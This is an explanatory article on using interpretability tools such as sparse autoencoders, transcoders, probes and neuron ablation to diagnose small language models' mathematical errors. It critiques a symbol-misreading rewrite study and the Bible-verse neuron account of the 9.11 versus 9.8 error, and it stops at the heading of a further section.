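# Using interpretability features to diagnose language model failures on mathematical reasoning

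## How activations and sparse features are read inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It answers a mathematics question the way it writes anything else, one small piece of text at a time, and it computes hundreds of thousands of intermediate numbers before each piece. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to work out what those numbers represent. Researchers use it to diagnose errors. For example, when a model states that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, the written answer doesn't show why the model made the mistake, so researchers look for the cause in the intermediate numbers.

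Much of this work uses problems from two datasets. GSM8K (Cobbe et al., 2021) contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic to solve. MATH (Hendrycks et al., 2021) contains 12,500 high-school competition problems, each with a worked solution.

The best AI systems are far past this level. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, and on November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Dozens of people have since re-run the computer check of the proof, according to the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The models whose internals researchers examine to study wrong answers are much smaller, mostly open ones with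 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A fault in one of them may not exist in a stronger system.

### One pass through the model

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words, or short runs of digits. Each token gets a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model that turns up in many of these studies), and the model revises that vector layer by layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are:

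x′ = x + (the outputs of all attention heads)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Without attention, the digits of a problem could not affect what the model computes at the equals sign. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original width. The inputs to the second matrix are the activations of the MLP's neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 of these neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all.

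Both steps add their output to the vector, so after any layer the vector is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have contributed. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they call its value at a given layer and token the hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then outputs the highest-scoring token or samples one of the high-scoring ones.

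### Why one neuron answers to several things

Some neurons stand for one thing, but others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

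A two-dimensional example is the easiest way to see how this can work. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes tiny networks trained to store five features in two numbers, with varying levels of feature rarity. When the features were rare enough, the network arranged them like the corners of a pentagon, with each direction 72 degrees from its neighbours. These directions overlap, so if one feature has the value 1, a reading along a neighbouring direction gives cos 72°, about 0.31, even when the neighbouring feature is absent. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes the false reading, but also shrinks the true one from 1 to 0.69. This works only when features seldom occur together. If both neighbours of an absent feature have the value 1, the false reading is 0.62, and the subtraction no longer removes it.

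A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that polysemantic neurons also appear when feature directions are orthogonal to each other but not aligned with the neurons. It therefore defines superposition by the overlap between feature directions, without reference to neurons. In both cases, interpreting the model means looking for directions in activation space, and a single neuron is just one such direction.

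### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train, separately from the language model, to find those directions. It takes an activation vector x and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary:

f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

E is the encoder matrix, D is the decoder matrix, b and c are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. The list f is much longer than x. For example, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* splits a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

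Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping most of f at zero. The classic loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where the left part is the reconstruction error and the right part is the L1 penalty. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the trade: a high λ forces more entries to zero and loses information, a low λ gives a faithful copy that is hard to interpret, and with no penalty the network could copy its input without separating anything.

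The L1 penalty grows with the size of each activation, so the SAE underestimates how strongly features fire. For example, if a single feature has a true strength of 4 and λ = 1, the loss (4 − f)² + f is lowest at f = 3.5. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and using a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest entries of f and sets the rest to zero. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, uses TopK for the same reason. In Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, k is 50, so each SAE must reconstruct all 4,096 numbers in a hidden state from 50 features.

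An SAE's reconstruction x̂ does not exactly match the hidden state x. The difference, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error, and a common measure can understate it. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place of the real hidden state. On the common measure, which uses a hidden state of all zeros as its baseline, the reconstruction preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. But zeroing the residual stream damages performance so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. On the measure they prefer, GPT-4 running on the reconstruction predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

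In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error vector, the part of x that an SAE fails to reconstruct, in Gemma 2 (Google's open model, in its 2 and 9 billion parameter versions) and Llama 3.1 8B. A simple linear function of x could predict about half of the error vector, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. They interpreted the predictable part as partly made of ordinary features that the dictionary had not yet learned. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size as SAEs grew wider, and new SAEs trained on it learned features that were harder to interpret. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Both parts of the error worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

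If the step that went wrong is in the reconstruction error, it has no feature or label, and a researcher who inspects only the features will attribute the failure to something else.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes what a hidden state contains. It does not describe how an MLP turns one set of features into the next, and an arithmetic error may well arise there. A transcoder is built for that. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but x is now the input to an MLP and the target is the MLP's output:

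‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where TC(x) = D f + c. Once trained, the transcoder can stand in for the MLP. The plain version handles one layer; a cross-layer transcoder takes in one MLP's input and helps to predict the outputs of all the later MLPs too.

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders and SAEs blind on Pythia-410M, a small research model. They shuffled 50 random transcoder features together with 50 from an SAE and judged each by the text that activated it most. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) allows a sharper comparison because it provides a network whose true features are known, with MLPs designed to add up a few known vectors. The transcoder's vectors matched the true ones more closely, with an average cosine similarity 52.6% higher than the SAE's.

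There are two reasons to be cautious about transcoders. First, a transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output through a different computation from the one the MLP performs, a point that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits to the researcher Chris Olah. Second, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that, in late layers, a substantial share of the active features were close copies of single neurons. Only these features had a stable match to something in the real MLP; the others varied more between training runs. Single neurons may therefore be a better unit of analysis than discussions of superposition suggest, and several studies of mathematical errors analyze neurons directly.

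Few researchers train these dictionaries from scratch. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2, Google's public collection of SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

### How features get their labels

A hundred thousand features are too many to read by hand, so another language model writes the labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model under study. For each feature, they picked 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it was active, marked the tokens that activated it, and asked Llama 3.1 70B for a short description. They estimated the cost at $200 per million features. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead labelled all 458,752 neurons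 in Llama 3.1 8B. Their explainer model wrote 25 candidate descriptions at a time, and they kept the best.

The best description here is the one that best predicts the neuron's activations. Another model, the simulator, uses the description to estimate how strongly the neuron fires at each token of some new text. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the real activations. For one neuron in the last layer, a description about stability and reliability scored 0.08, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Across the neurons that people had also labelled by hand, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55.

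Paulo and colleagues prefer detection, a test that takes less compute, in which a model is given a feature's label and classifies whole excerpts by whether they activate the feature. Researchers often report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen activating excerpt a higher score than a randomly chosen non-activating one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector reaches 1. The same measure works for detectors of wrong answers, where it is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random right one.

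A bad label can still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well because it covers every firing, but the feature doesn't fire at most occurrences of the word. One remedy is to make the test harder. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also tests labels on text where the feature is silent but another feature with a similar direction fires.

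A feature's score can also depend on chance, such as which excerpts are sampled for the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly on Pythia-160M and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, changing the text corpus, the random sample of excerpts, the explainer model or the wording of the label. Average scores stayed fairly steady, but the rankings changed. On most of their metrics, including detection, the ten top-scoring features in one random sample overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would give. This instability hardly matters for claims about a whole dictionary, but it does matter for diagnosis, which usually relies on a handful of features.

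Labels are also limited by the text they are written from. Choi and colleagues based theirs on the excerpts with the highest activations, and they note that neurons with a large influence on an answer often have more ordinary activations, which the label may not describe. Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Its detection score was 0.6, barely above chance. For such features they propose intervention scoring, which measures whether a description fits the text the model writes when a researcher alters the feature.

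### Active, readable, or responsible

Suppose a model answers 75 when asked for 47 + 38, and a feature labeled "carrying in addition" is active at the equals sign. This shows that something that tends to accompany carrying is present, but not whether the feature influences the answer.

A probe tests something else, namely whether a quantity is there to be read. The researcher collects hidden states from many sums, notes which sums need a carry, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that

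p = σ(w·x + b)

comes out near 1 for sums with a carry and near 0 for the others (σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1). If the probe works on new sums, the hidden state holds the information. Later layers may still ignore it. It is also possible that the probe has learned to do the task by itself, and in 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this: train the same probe on arbitrary labels and see how well it does there. A probe that does well on those too says little about the model.

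The logit lens is another way to read activations, and it needs no training. It takes the hidden state from an intermediate layer and applies the matrix that normally turns the last hidden state into token scores. If the correct answer, 85, has the top score at layer 20 but 75 has it at layer 28, the layers in between displaced the correct answer. The result is often gibberish in early layers, because the hidden states there are not yet in a form that the matrix can decode.

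To show that a component is responsible for an answer, a researcher has to change it and see whether the answer changes. Ablation sets the component to zero. Clamping holds it at a value of the researcher's choosing. Activation patching copies in the value it had during another run, for instance one where the model got the sum right. A made-up example shows how these differ. Let m be the score of 75 minus the score of 85, and let it depend on two features:

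m = 0.5A + ReLU(2B − 1) − 1.5

In the failed run A is 4 and B is 1. In a successful run on a similar sum, A was 0.5.

| Change | A | B | m | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 75 |
| Ablate A | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 85 |
| Ablate B | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 75 |
| Clamp B at 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 75 |
| Patch A from the successful run | 0.5 | 1 | −0.25 | 85 |

In a real model, the researcher also has to keep the transcoder's reconstruction error from distorting the test. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) both do this by changing the feature list from f to f′ and adding only the difference, D(f′ − f), to the real MLP's output. The part of the output that the transcoder failed to capture is therefore unchanged.

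Each of these tests requires a separate run of the model, and a dictionary may hold 100,000 features or more. Gradient attribution instead estimates the effect of ablating each feature by multiplying its activation by the gradient, the rate at which m changes as the feature changes. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all features. For A the estimate is 4 × 0.5 = 2, and ablating A lowers m by exactly 2. For B the gradient is 2, so the estimate is also 1 × 2 = 2, but ablating B lowers m by only 1 because the ReLU's output stops changing once B drops below 0.5. Attribution therefore ranks the two features equally, even though only ablating A corrects the sum.

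Between two transcoder features the calculation is simpler. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one, at the same token, is

(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder direction · the later feature's encoder direction)

Only the activation depends on the problem the model is given. The dot product is computed from the weights, so a researcher can find which features feed into which others without running the model on any problem. The weights can also be used to find which vocabulary tokens would activate a feature most. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, these tokens include "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for Polish and other Slavic surnames.

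## Misread mathematical symbols and rewritten questions

In mathematics, a pair of vertical bars marks an absolute value. In code, a single bar can join two commands, and in plain text it often divides the columns of a table. A language model's training data contains all these uses, so the model has to infer from context which one applies. If it infers the wrong one, it may solve a different problem from the one it was given.

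Wang, Loakman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploring Task Performance with Interpretable Models via Sparse Auto-Encoders* that models with about 7 billion parameters often misread mathematical symbols, and that SAE features reveal these mistakes. They had GPT-4 rewrite the questions in which they detected a misread symbol, and accuracy on MATH rose by 10 to 18 percentage points. It is much less clear that the features contributed to the rise.

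### How the pipeline works

Wang and colleagues studied four instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Phi-3 Small (7B). For each model, they trained an SAE on the activations of one MLP near the middle of the network, usually in layer 12 or 13. The SAEs use a classic L1 penalty, but the encoder and decoder share weights, so the same direction both detects a feature and writes it back. The training text contained 12.3 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, including 200 million tokens of worked mathematics.

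About 1% of the features, or roughly 80 of 8,192, are active at a time. GPT-4 wrote the labels, and Wang and colleagues report that more than 93% of the features it could interpret still matched their labels on new text.

They describe the dictionary's size, 8,192, as four times that of the MLP's activations, which doesn't fit Llama, whose MLPs have 14,336 neurons and an output of 4,096 numbers. If they trained the SAE on the neurons, it has fewer features than the MLP has neurons, and unrelated concepts it is supposed to separate probably still share a feature.

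Each question then goes through five steps:

1. The model reads the question, and the SAE lists the most active features on each mathematical symbol.
2. A rule compares these features with a prepared list of mathematical ones. If a symbol's dominant features don't match, the rule flags the symbol as ambiguous.
3. GPT-4 explains the flagged symbols and rewrites the whole question.
4. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, checks that the two versions are equivalent. If they aren't, the pipeline generates a new version.
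5. The original model answers the rewritten question.

Nothing inside the model changes at any point. The features only determine which questions go to GPT-4 and which symbols it explains.

### The absolute-value example

The paper's worked example is this question: if |4x + 2| = 10 and x < 0, what is the value of x? The absolute value means that 4x + 2 is either 10, which gives x = 2, or −10, which gives x = −3. Since x must be negative, the answer is −3.

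Phi-3 was asked to solve |4x + 2| = 10 for x < 0. It first assumed that x was a positive integer, then wrote 4x + 2 = 10 without the absolute value bars and answered 2. GPT-4 rewrote the question with the symbols in words, as "the absolute value of 4x+2" and "x is less than 0". Given that version, Phi-3 worked through both cases, rejected 2 because x had to be negative, and answered −3.

These are the labels of the three most active features on each symbol, slightly shortened:

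| Symbol | Strongest feature | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value bars | Code language, including programming and math functions | Numerical and mathematical expressions or symbols | URLs, hashtags, alphanumeric characters |
| Less-than sign | Punctuation, especially commas and hyphenated numbers; discourse markers | Words and phrases about personal experiences or events | Special symbols and numerical values |

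The labels on the less-than sign fit the explanation that the symbol was misread, but the labels on the bars fit it much less well. The bars' two strongest labels both mention mathematics, so the rule as described should arguably let the bars pass, yet they are missing from Phi-3's equation.

Phi-3 may also have understood the absolute value bars and dropped them because it took x to be positive, which would make 4x + 2 positive and dropping the bars correct. Its only mistake could then be with the less-than sign, which would fit the labels better. GPT-4 replaced both symbols at once, so we can't tell from the corrected answer whether Phi-3 had misread the bars too. Two more runs, each with only one of the symbols in words, would have helped. Wang and colleagues also don't name the model that the labels come from, so the features may not be Phi-3's.

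Reading features at the symbol itself has a more general problem. These models process text from left to right, so their computation at a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The only word of the question before the opening bar is "If", which isn't enough for Phi-3 to identify the bar as the start of an absolute value, so a feature for code is a reasonable response. The model may represent the right meaning a few tokens later, or in a layer above the one with the SAE, but the pipeline would still flag the symbol.

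### Functions, operators and numbers

Wang and colleagues sorted the symbols in a collection of errors into three classes: functions (names such as cos, sin and sqrt), operators (signs such as + and −, but also variables such as x and y), and numbers (digits).

Wang and colleagues report that numbers cause the least ambiguity, though models misread some decimals, such as 9.11. Operators cause trouble because they are common outside mathematics. A model can also recognise an operator correctly but apply it at the wrong point in a calculation, which is a different kind of error. Mathematical functions sometimes activate features for functions in computer code. Wang and colleagues give no counts, so the ranking rests on their reading of the examples.

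They mention tokenisation as a further difficulty. MATH problems use the typesetting language LaTeX, in which \dfrac{1}{2} prints a full-size one half. A tokeniser can split this command into "\", "d" and "frac", which leaves the pipeline with no single token that represents the fraction. The strongest feature on the "d" might relate to the letter, a derivative or a variable called d. The rule could flag that feature even if the model combines the pieces correctly at "frac".

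This part of the theory would be easy to test by replacing every \dfrac with \frac, a LaTeX command that means the same thing but leaves the fraction's size to the context. This would remove the stray "d" without changing the wording of the question, and it would not need GPT-4.

### The scores on MATH

All four models improved in each of the seven subjects in MATH. Llama went from 30.6% to 48.6%, Mistral from 28.3% to 41.2%, Gemma from 27.9% to 38.6%, and Phi-3 from 22.9% to 33.2%.

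Wang and colleagues support this with a paired t-test for each model, and every p-value is below 0.001. For Llama and Mistral, a t-test on eight pairs of numbers, the seven subject scores and the total, reproduces the published values. The test therefore compares averages rather than individual questions, and one of the eight pairs combines the other seven. It supports the claim that the gain is consistent across subjects, but does not show what causes it.

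The scores on the original questions are harder to explain. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) and Google's *Gemma* (2024) all give MATH scores for these models or closely related ones. The last three columns of the table show the scores each company measured without this rewriting.

| Model | Original (Wang) | Rewritten (Wang) | Meta | Microsoft | Google |
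|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.6 | 48.6 | 51.9 | 47.6 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 28.3 | 41.2 | 13.0 | 15 to 19 | – |
| Gemma 7B | 27.9 | 38.6 | – | 13.6 | 24.3 |
| Phi-3 Small | 22.9 | 33.2 | – | 34.6 | – |

Meta and Microsoft had the models write out their steps (a chain of thought) with no worked examples in the prompt, while Google supplied four examples. The exact versions of Mistral and Gemma may also differ.

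Even so, on the original questions, Llama scores 21 points below Meta's figure and Phi-3 scores 12 points below Microsoft's. Rewriting the questions raises both models to roughly the scores their developers reported for the originals. For these two models, the simplest explanation is that something in the test lowered their scores and the rewritten questions avoided it.

Mistral and Gemma have the opposite problem. Their starting scores are higher than every published score the table lists for them, which a bad prompt can't explain. The four starting scores are also closer together, between 23 and 31, than the published ones, which range from 13 to 52. Wang and colleagues don't describe their prompt or how they graded the answers, so the reason is hard to guess.

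Prompt format can greatly affect how well small models perform. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) reports that Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter relative of Phi-3 Small, solved only 2.5% of a set of grade 8 problems, although Microsoft had measured it at 82.5% on GSM8K. The paper gives a mismatch between the prompt template and the model's expected chat format as a possible cause, but nobody inspected the transcripts to confirm it. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* says that putting "##" before the question noticeably improves Phi-3 Mini's results on many benchmarks, even though "##" doesn't explain any mathematical symbol.

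The subject scores offer a rough test of the theory. If misread notation were the main obstacle, gains should be larger in precalculus, which is full of sines and cosines, than in prealgebra, which is mostly ordinary arithmetic. But Llama gained 25.5 points in prealgebra and 12.4 in precalculus, and Phi-3 gained 16.0 in prealgebra and 9.2 in precalculus. Mistral gained more in precalculus, 15.5 points against 10.2, and Gemma gained about the same in both. These results are only weak evidence against the theory, because precalculus problems are also harder, and a model can read one correctly and still fail to solve it.

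All these scores come from an earlier generation of small models. In April 2025, *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) described a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters that solves 94.6% of MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of the same dataset. Its gains came from further training, without GPT-4 rewriting the test questions.

### Does GPT-4 do the work?

GPT-4 was much stronger than any of the four models tested, so it may simply have made the questions easier, and the features may have been irrelevant.

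Wang and colleagues anticipate this objection. They reply that their method uses GPT-4 only when the features predict a misreading, and that GPT-4 supplies extra information "rather than globally rewriting the input". They add that it could be replaced by another model, such as a fine-tuned Llama or T5 (an older Google model), or even by a set of rules. They argue that relying on GPT-4 for everything would leave the problem to a stronger model and make the method hard to use where computing power is limited.

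The reply explains when GPT-4 acts but not why its text helps. In the mathematics pipeline, GPT-4 rewrites the entire question once the rule has flagged a symbol, and Wang and colleagues report no results with the proposed substitutes.

They also don't report how many questions the rule flagged, so we can't tell how much rewriting helped on the flagged questions. The overall gain equals the share of questions that GPT-4 rewrote multiplied by the average gain on those questions. Llama's overall gain of 18 points would require an average gain of 54 points on the rewritten questions if the rule flagged a third of all questions, but only 20 points if it flagged 90% of them.

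The second case is more plausible because the error analysis lists +, −, x and y among the symbols that are often ambiguous, and most competition problems contain at least one of them. In that case, the features filter out almost no questions, and the method is close to having GPT-4 rewrite the whole test.

Three controls would separate the possibilities:

- **Rewrite every question without looking at features.** If accuracy rises just as much, the features added nothing.
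- **Rewrite questions around symbols that the rule did not flag.** If the flags pick out real misreadings, this should help much less.
- **Ablate the non-mathematical feature.** In the worked example, this would mean setting the feature for personal experiences to zero at the less-than sign and giving Phi-3 the original question. If it then answered −3, the feature would be part of the cause.

The paper includes none of these controls. Its appendix contains the t-tests and the training details. The third control would have been the most informative, because only it tests the diagnosis inside the model, and the SAE needed for it already existed. Even counting how often flagged symbols appear in questions the model answers correctly would have been useful. If they are as common there as in questions it gets wrong, a flag does not help identify errors.

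A rewritten question can also give away part of the solution. Wang and colleagues applied a similar method to metaphors in the other half of their paper, and one example there shows this risk. When asked whether "flowed" is literal or metaphorical in "The champagne flowed at the wedding", Phi-3 answered that it was literal. GPT-4 then came close to stating the answer by adding a note that "flowed" implies a free and plentiful availability, and Phi-3 changed its answer to metaphorical.

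The same could happen in mathematics. "4x + 2 is ten away from zero, in either direction" is equivalent to |4x + 2| = 10, but it also includes a hint to consider two cases. Gemini's check would accept this rewrite because it tests only for equivalence. The published rewrite of the absolute-value question is cleaner, but it is only one example out of thousands.

Equivalent wordings can change a model's behaviour even without a hint or a misreading. Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024), in *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*, took 1,000 equations, each written in two orders. They had GPT-4o write a word problem for each version and then convert the problem back into an equation. It recovered the original order 52% of the time and the reverse order 0.2% of the time. The word problems therefore reflected the order of the equation, although that order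 makes no mathematical difference.

Putting symbols into words doesn't always help either. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) used puzzles about how languages build their numbers. In English, for example, "twenty three" means twenty plus three, but the plus is unspoken. Models other than o1-mini, which was already at ceiling, did significantly better when the puzzles included the missing operations as familiar symbols such as +. Making the operation explicit helped there, and GPT-4 may be doing the same thing when it spells out a MATH question.

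### Does knowing the symbols help?

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *STEM-PoM*, tested the theory another way, by teaching a model what symbols mean and checking whether its mathematics improved. They used a dataset of 2,109 symbols from scientific articles, which experts classified as variables, constants, operators or unit descriptors. The right class depends on context. In y = mx + p, y is a variable, but in a formula for a model's training loss it can stand for fixed target labels, which makes it a constant.

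Language models of the time were not very good at classifying mathematical symbols. With the full article as context, GPT-4o scored 68.5% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51.7%. These figures are unweighted averages over the four classes, which slightly overstate the models' accuracy because variables were the hardest class for both and make up 58% of the dataset. When every symbol counts equally, GPT-4o scores about 66% and Llama about 46%, so Llama does worse than the 58% it would get by answering "variable" every time.

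Zou and colleagues then fine-tuned four models on the dataset. Llama 3.1 70B's score on classifying symbols with ten sentences of context rose from 53.0% to 62.4%, but its MATH score rose only from 47.1% to 48.8%. Across the four models, MATH scores rose by 0.2 to 2.2 points. Zou and colleagues conclude that understanding symbols contributes to mathematical reasoning, but they did not fine-tune comparison models on other scientific text, so these small gains may have a different source.

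Rewriting gave gains of 10 to 18 points. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because these models are larger and classifying a symbol is a narrower skill than using it. Still, if confusion about symbols lowered small models' scores by that much, one would expect a nine-point improvement in classifying symbols to raise scores by more than two points.

### Changing only the notation

GPT-4's rewrites change the symbols, the wording and perhaps the difficulty, while newer test sets change only the notation. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) renames the variables in 1,051 advanced problems. One version uses helpful names, such as populationDensity, and another uses misleading ones, such as primeFieldOrder for a variable that is a real number. A program rejects any name that the problem already uses. A drop in accuracy between the two versions would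 have to come from the names.

Researchers can also ask the model to write down how it reads a formula. *Can Large Language Models Correctly Interpret Equations with Errors?* (2025) had models convert equations typed by students into a standard format. Misread symbols caused some errors, but the most accurate models went wrong most often when a student mentioned an attachment that the model had never received. In one such case, two models reported the same two equations, neither of which the student had typed.

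Questions that redefine a symbol test for the opposite fault, where the model keeps using the symbol's usual meaning. One task in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) tells the model to redefine π as 462 and then asks for its first digit. The smallest model in every family beat chance, but in more than half of the families the largest model scored at or below chance. Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues found a similar pattern with physical constants and units of measure in *Pitfalls of Scale* (2025). Larger models did worse and were more confident in their wrong answers, and no prompting strategy fully stopped them from falling back on memorised values.

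Examples may work better than instructions for giving a symbol a new meaning. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) describes a demonstration in which the prompt gave 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, then asked for 8 − 3. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro all treated the minus sign as addition and answered 11, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 5. The demonstration used only one question, and the models are now old.

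*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) introduces GSM8k+, which keeps the original GSM8K word problems but gives +, −, * and / new meanings in each one and includes the definitions in the prompt. This is meant to stop models from reciting answers they saw in training, but it also reveals some misreadings without access to activations. For example, if + is defined as a + b − 2, then 30 + 20 is 48, and a model that answers 50 has used ordinary addition.

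## Why models say 9.11 is larger than 9.8

Models can misread a decimal point just as they can misread an absolute value bar. As a decimal, 9.8 is larger than 9.11 because eight tenths is more than one tenth. But in software versions, dates and Bible verses, the second part is a whole number, so version 9.11 comes after version 9.8, September 11 after September 8, and chapter 9, verse 11 after verse 8.

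In 2024, many language models ranked 9.11 above 9.8. The error suits interpretability research because the question fits on one line, has a single right answer, and open models small enough to inspect get it wrong. Two studies of Llama 3.1 8B corrected the answer by changing something inside the model, but they found different causes. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, attributed the error to neurons for unrelated concepts such as Bible verses, while *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) attributed it to the format of the prompt.

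### The Bible-verse neurons

*Monitor* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, October 2024) demonstrates a Transluce tool of the same name, which lets a user chat with Llama 3.1 8B and see which neurons are active or which ones push towards a particular output token. The tool uses the neuron descriptions by Choi and colleagues, so a user can search for neurons in ordinary language and strengthen or weaken a whole group at once. Its AI linter, named after programs that flag suspicious lines of code, groups neurons by description and highlights groups that look out of place.

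Monitor showed that neurons for the September 11 attacks, gravity and Bible verses contributed to the wrong answer to the question about 9.8 and 9.11. Americans write September 11 as 9/11, gravity at the Earth's surface accelerates objects at 9.8 metres per second squared, and both numbers look like Bible chapter and verse numbers.

Meng and colleagues then tested whether these neurons also affected answers to other questions. They gave Llama 1,280 number comparisons and set groups of 500 neurons, each about 0.1% of the model's total, to zero.

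| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 500 random neurons | 54 to 57% |
| 500 Bible-verse neurons | 76% |
| Combined set | 77% in the text, 79% in the table |

With 1,280 comparisons, chance alone moves an accuracy of 55% by about 3 points either way, so the random neurons made no detectable difference and the Bible-verse neurons clearly did. Sandoval later understated this result as a 21% reduction in the error rate. Accuracy rose by 21 points, which cut the error rate by nearly half, from 45% to 24%. Whether the combined set scored 77% or 79%, it did little better than the Bible-verse neurons alone.

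Random neurons are a fairly weak control, though. Most neurons do very little on any given token, so zeroing 500 at random barely disturbs the model. A stronger control would zero 500 neurons that are just as active on these numbers but have unrelated labels.

### Four explanations for one result

In his conference talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt listed this error among the puzzling behaviours that his team had used Monitor to understand. The write-up, which he co-authored, is more cautious and offers several explanations.

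Llama may be treating the numbers as chapter and verse, where 9.11 comes after 9.8. If so, zeroing the neurons should help with pairs like 9.8 and 9.11, where verse order and decimal order disagree, but have no effect on pairs like 9.8 and 9.3, where they agree.

Alternatively, the Bible-verse neurons may add irrelevant information to the residual stream, which makes the comparison harder for later layers without pushing the model toward a particular wrong order. If so, zeroing them should help with all kinds of number pairs, and so should zeroing other equally active irrelevant neurons.

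The neurons' labels may also be too narrow, even though the neurons do cause the error. The labels reflect only the strongest activations, which may come from scripture. At lower activations, the same neurons might respond to any two whole numbers joined by a punctuation mark, including version numbers and dates.

Finally, the result may be overfitted, meaning that these 500 neurons happen to suit these comparisons and would not help with others.

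An overall accuracy of 76% is compatible with all four explanations. The 55% baseline is also ambiguous, because a model could get about half of the comparisons right either by guessing or by consistently applying a wrong rule that fails on about half of the pairs. Sorting the 1,280 answers by whether verse order and decimal order agree would distinguish guessing from applying a wrong rule, and misreading from distraction.

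One user reported a similar repair in the comments under *Introducing Transluce: A Letter from the Founders*. Llama had said that "berry" contains no r's. Monitor showed neurons for currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees, and when the user suppressed those neurons, Llama counted two r's. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how easily someone can arrive at a plausible story by looking through a list of active concepts, finding one linked to the error, and suppressing it. Without the 1,280 comparisons, the Bible-verse result would also be anecdotal.

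### An error that depends on the prompt

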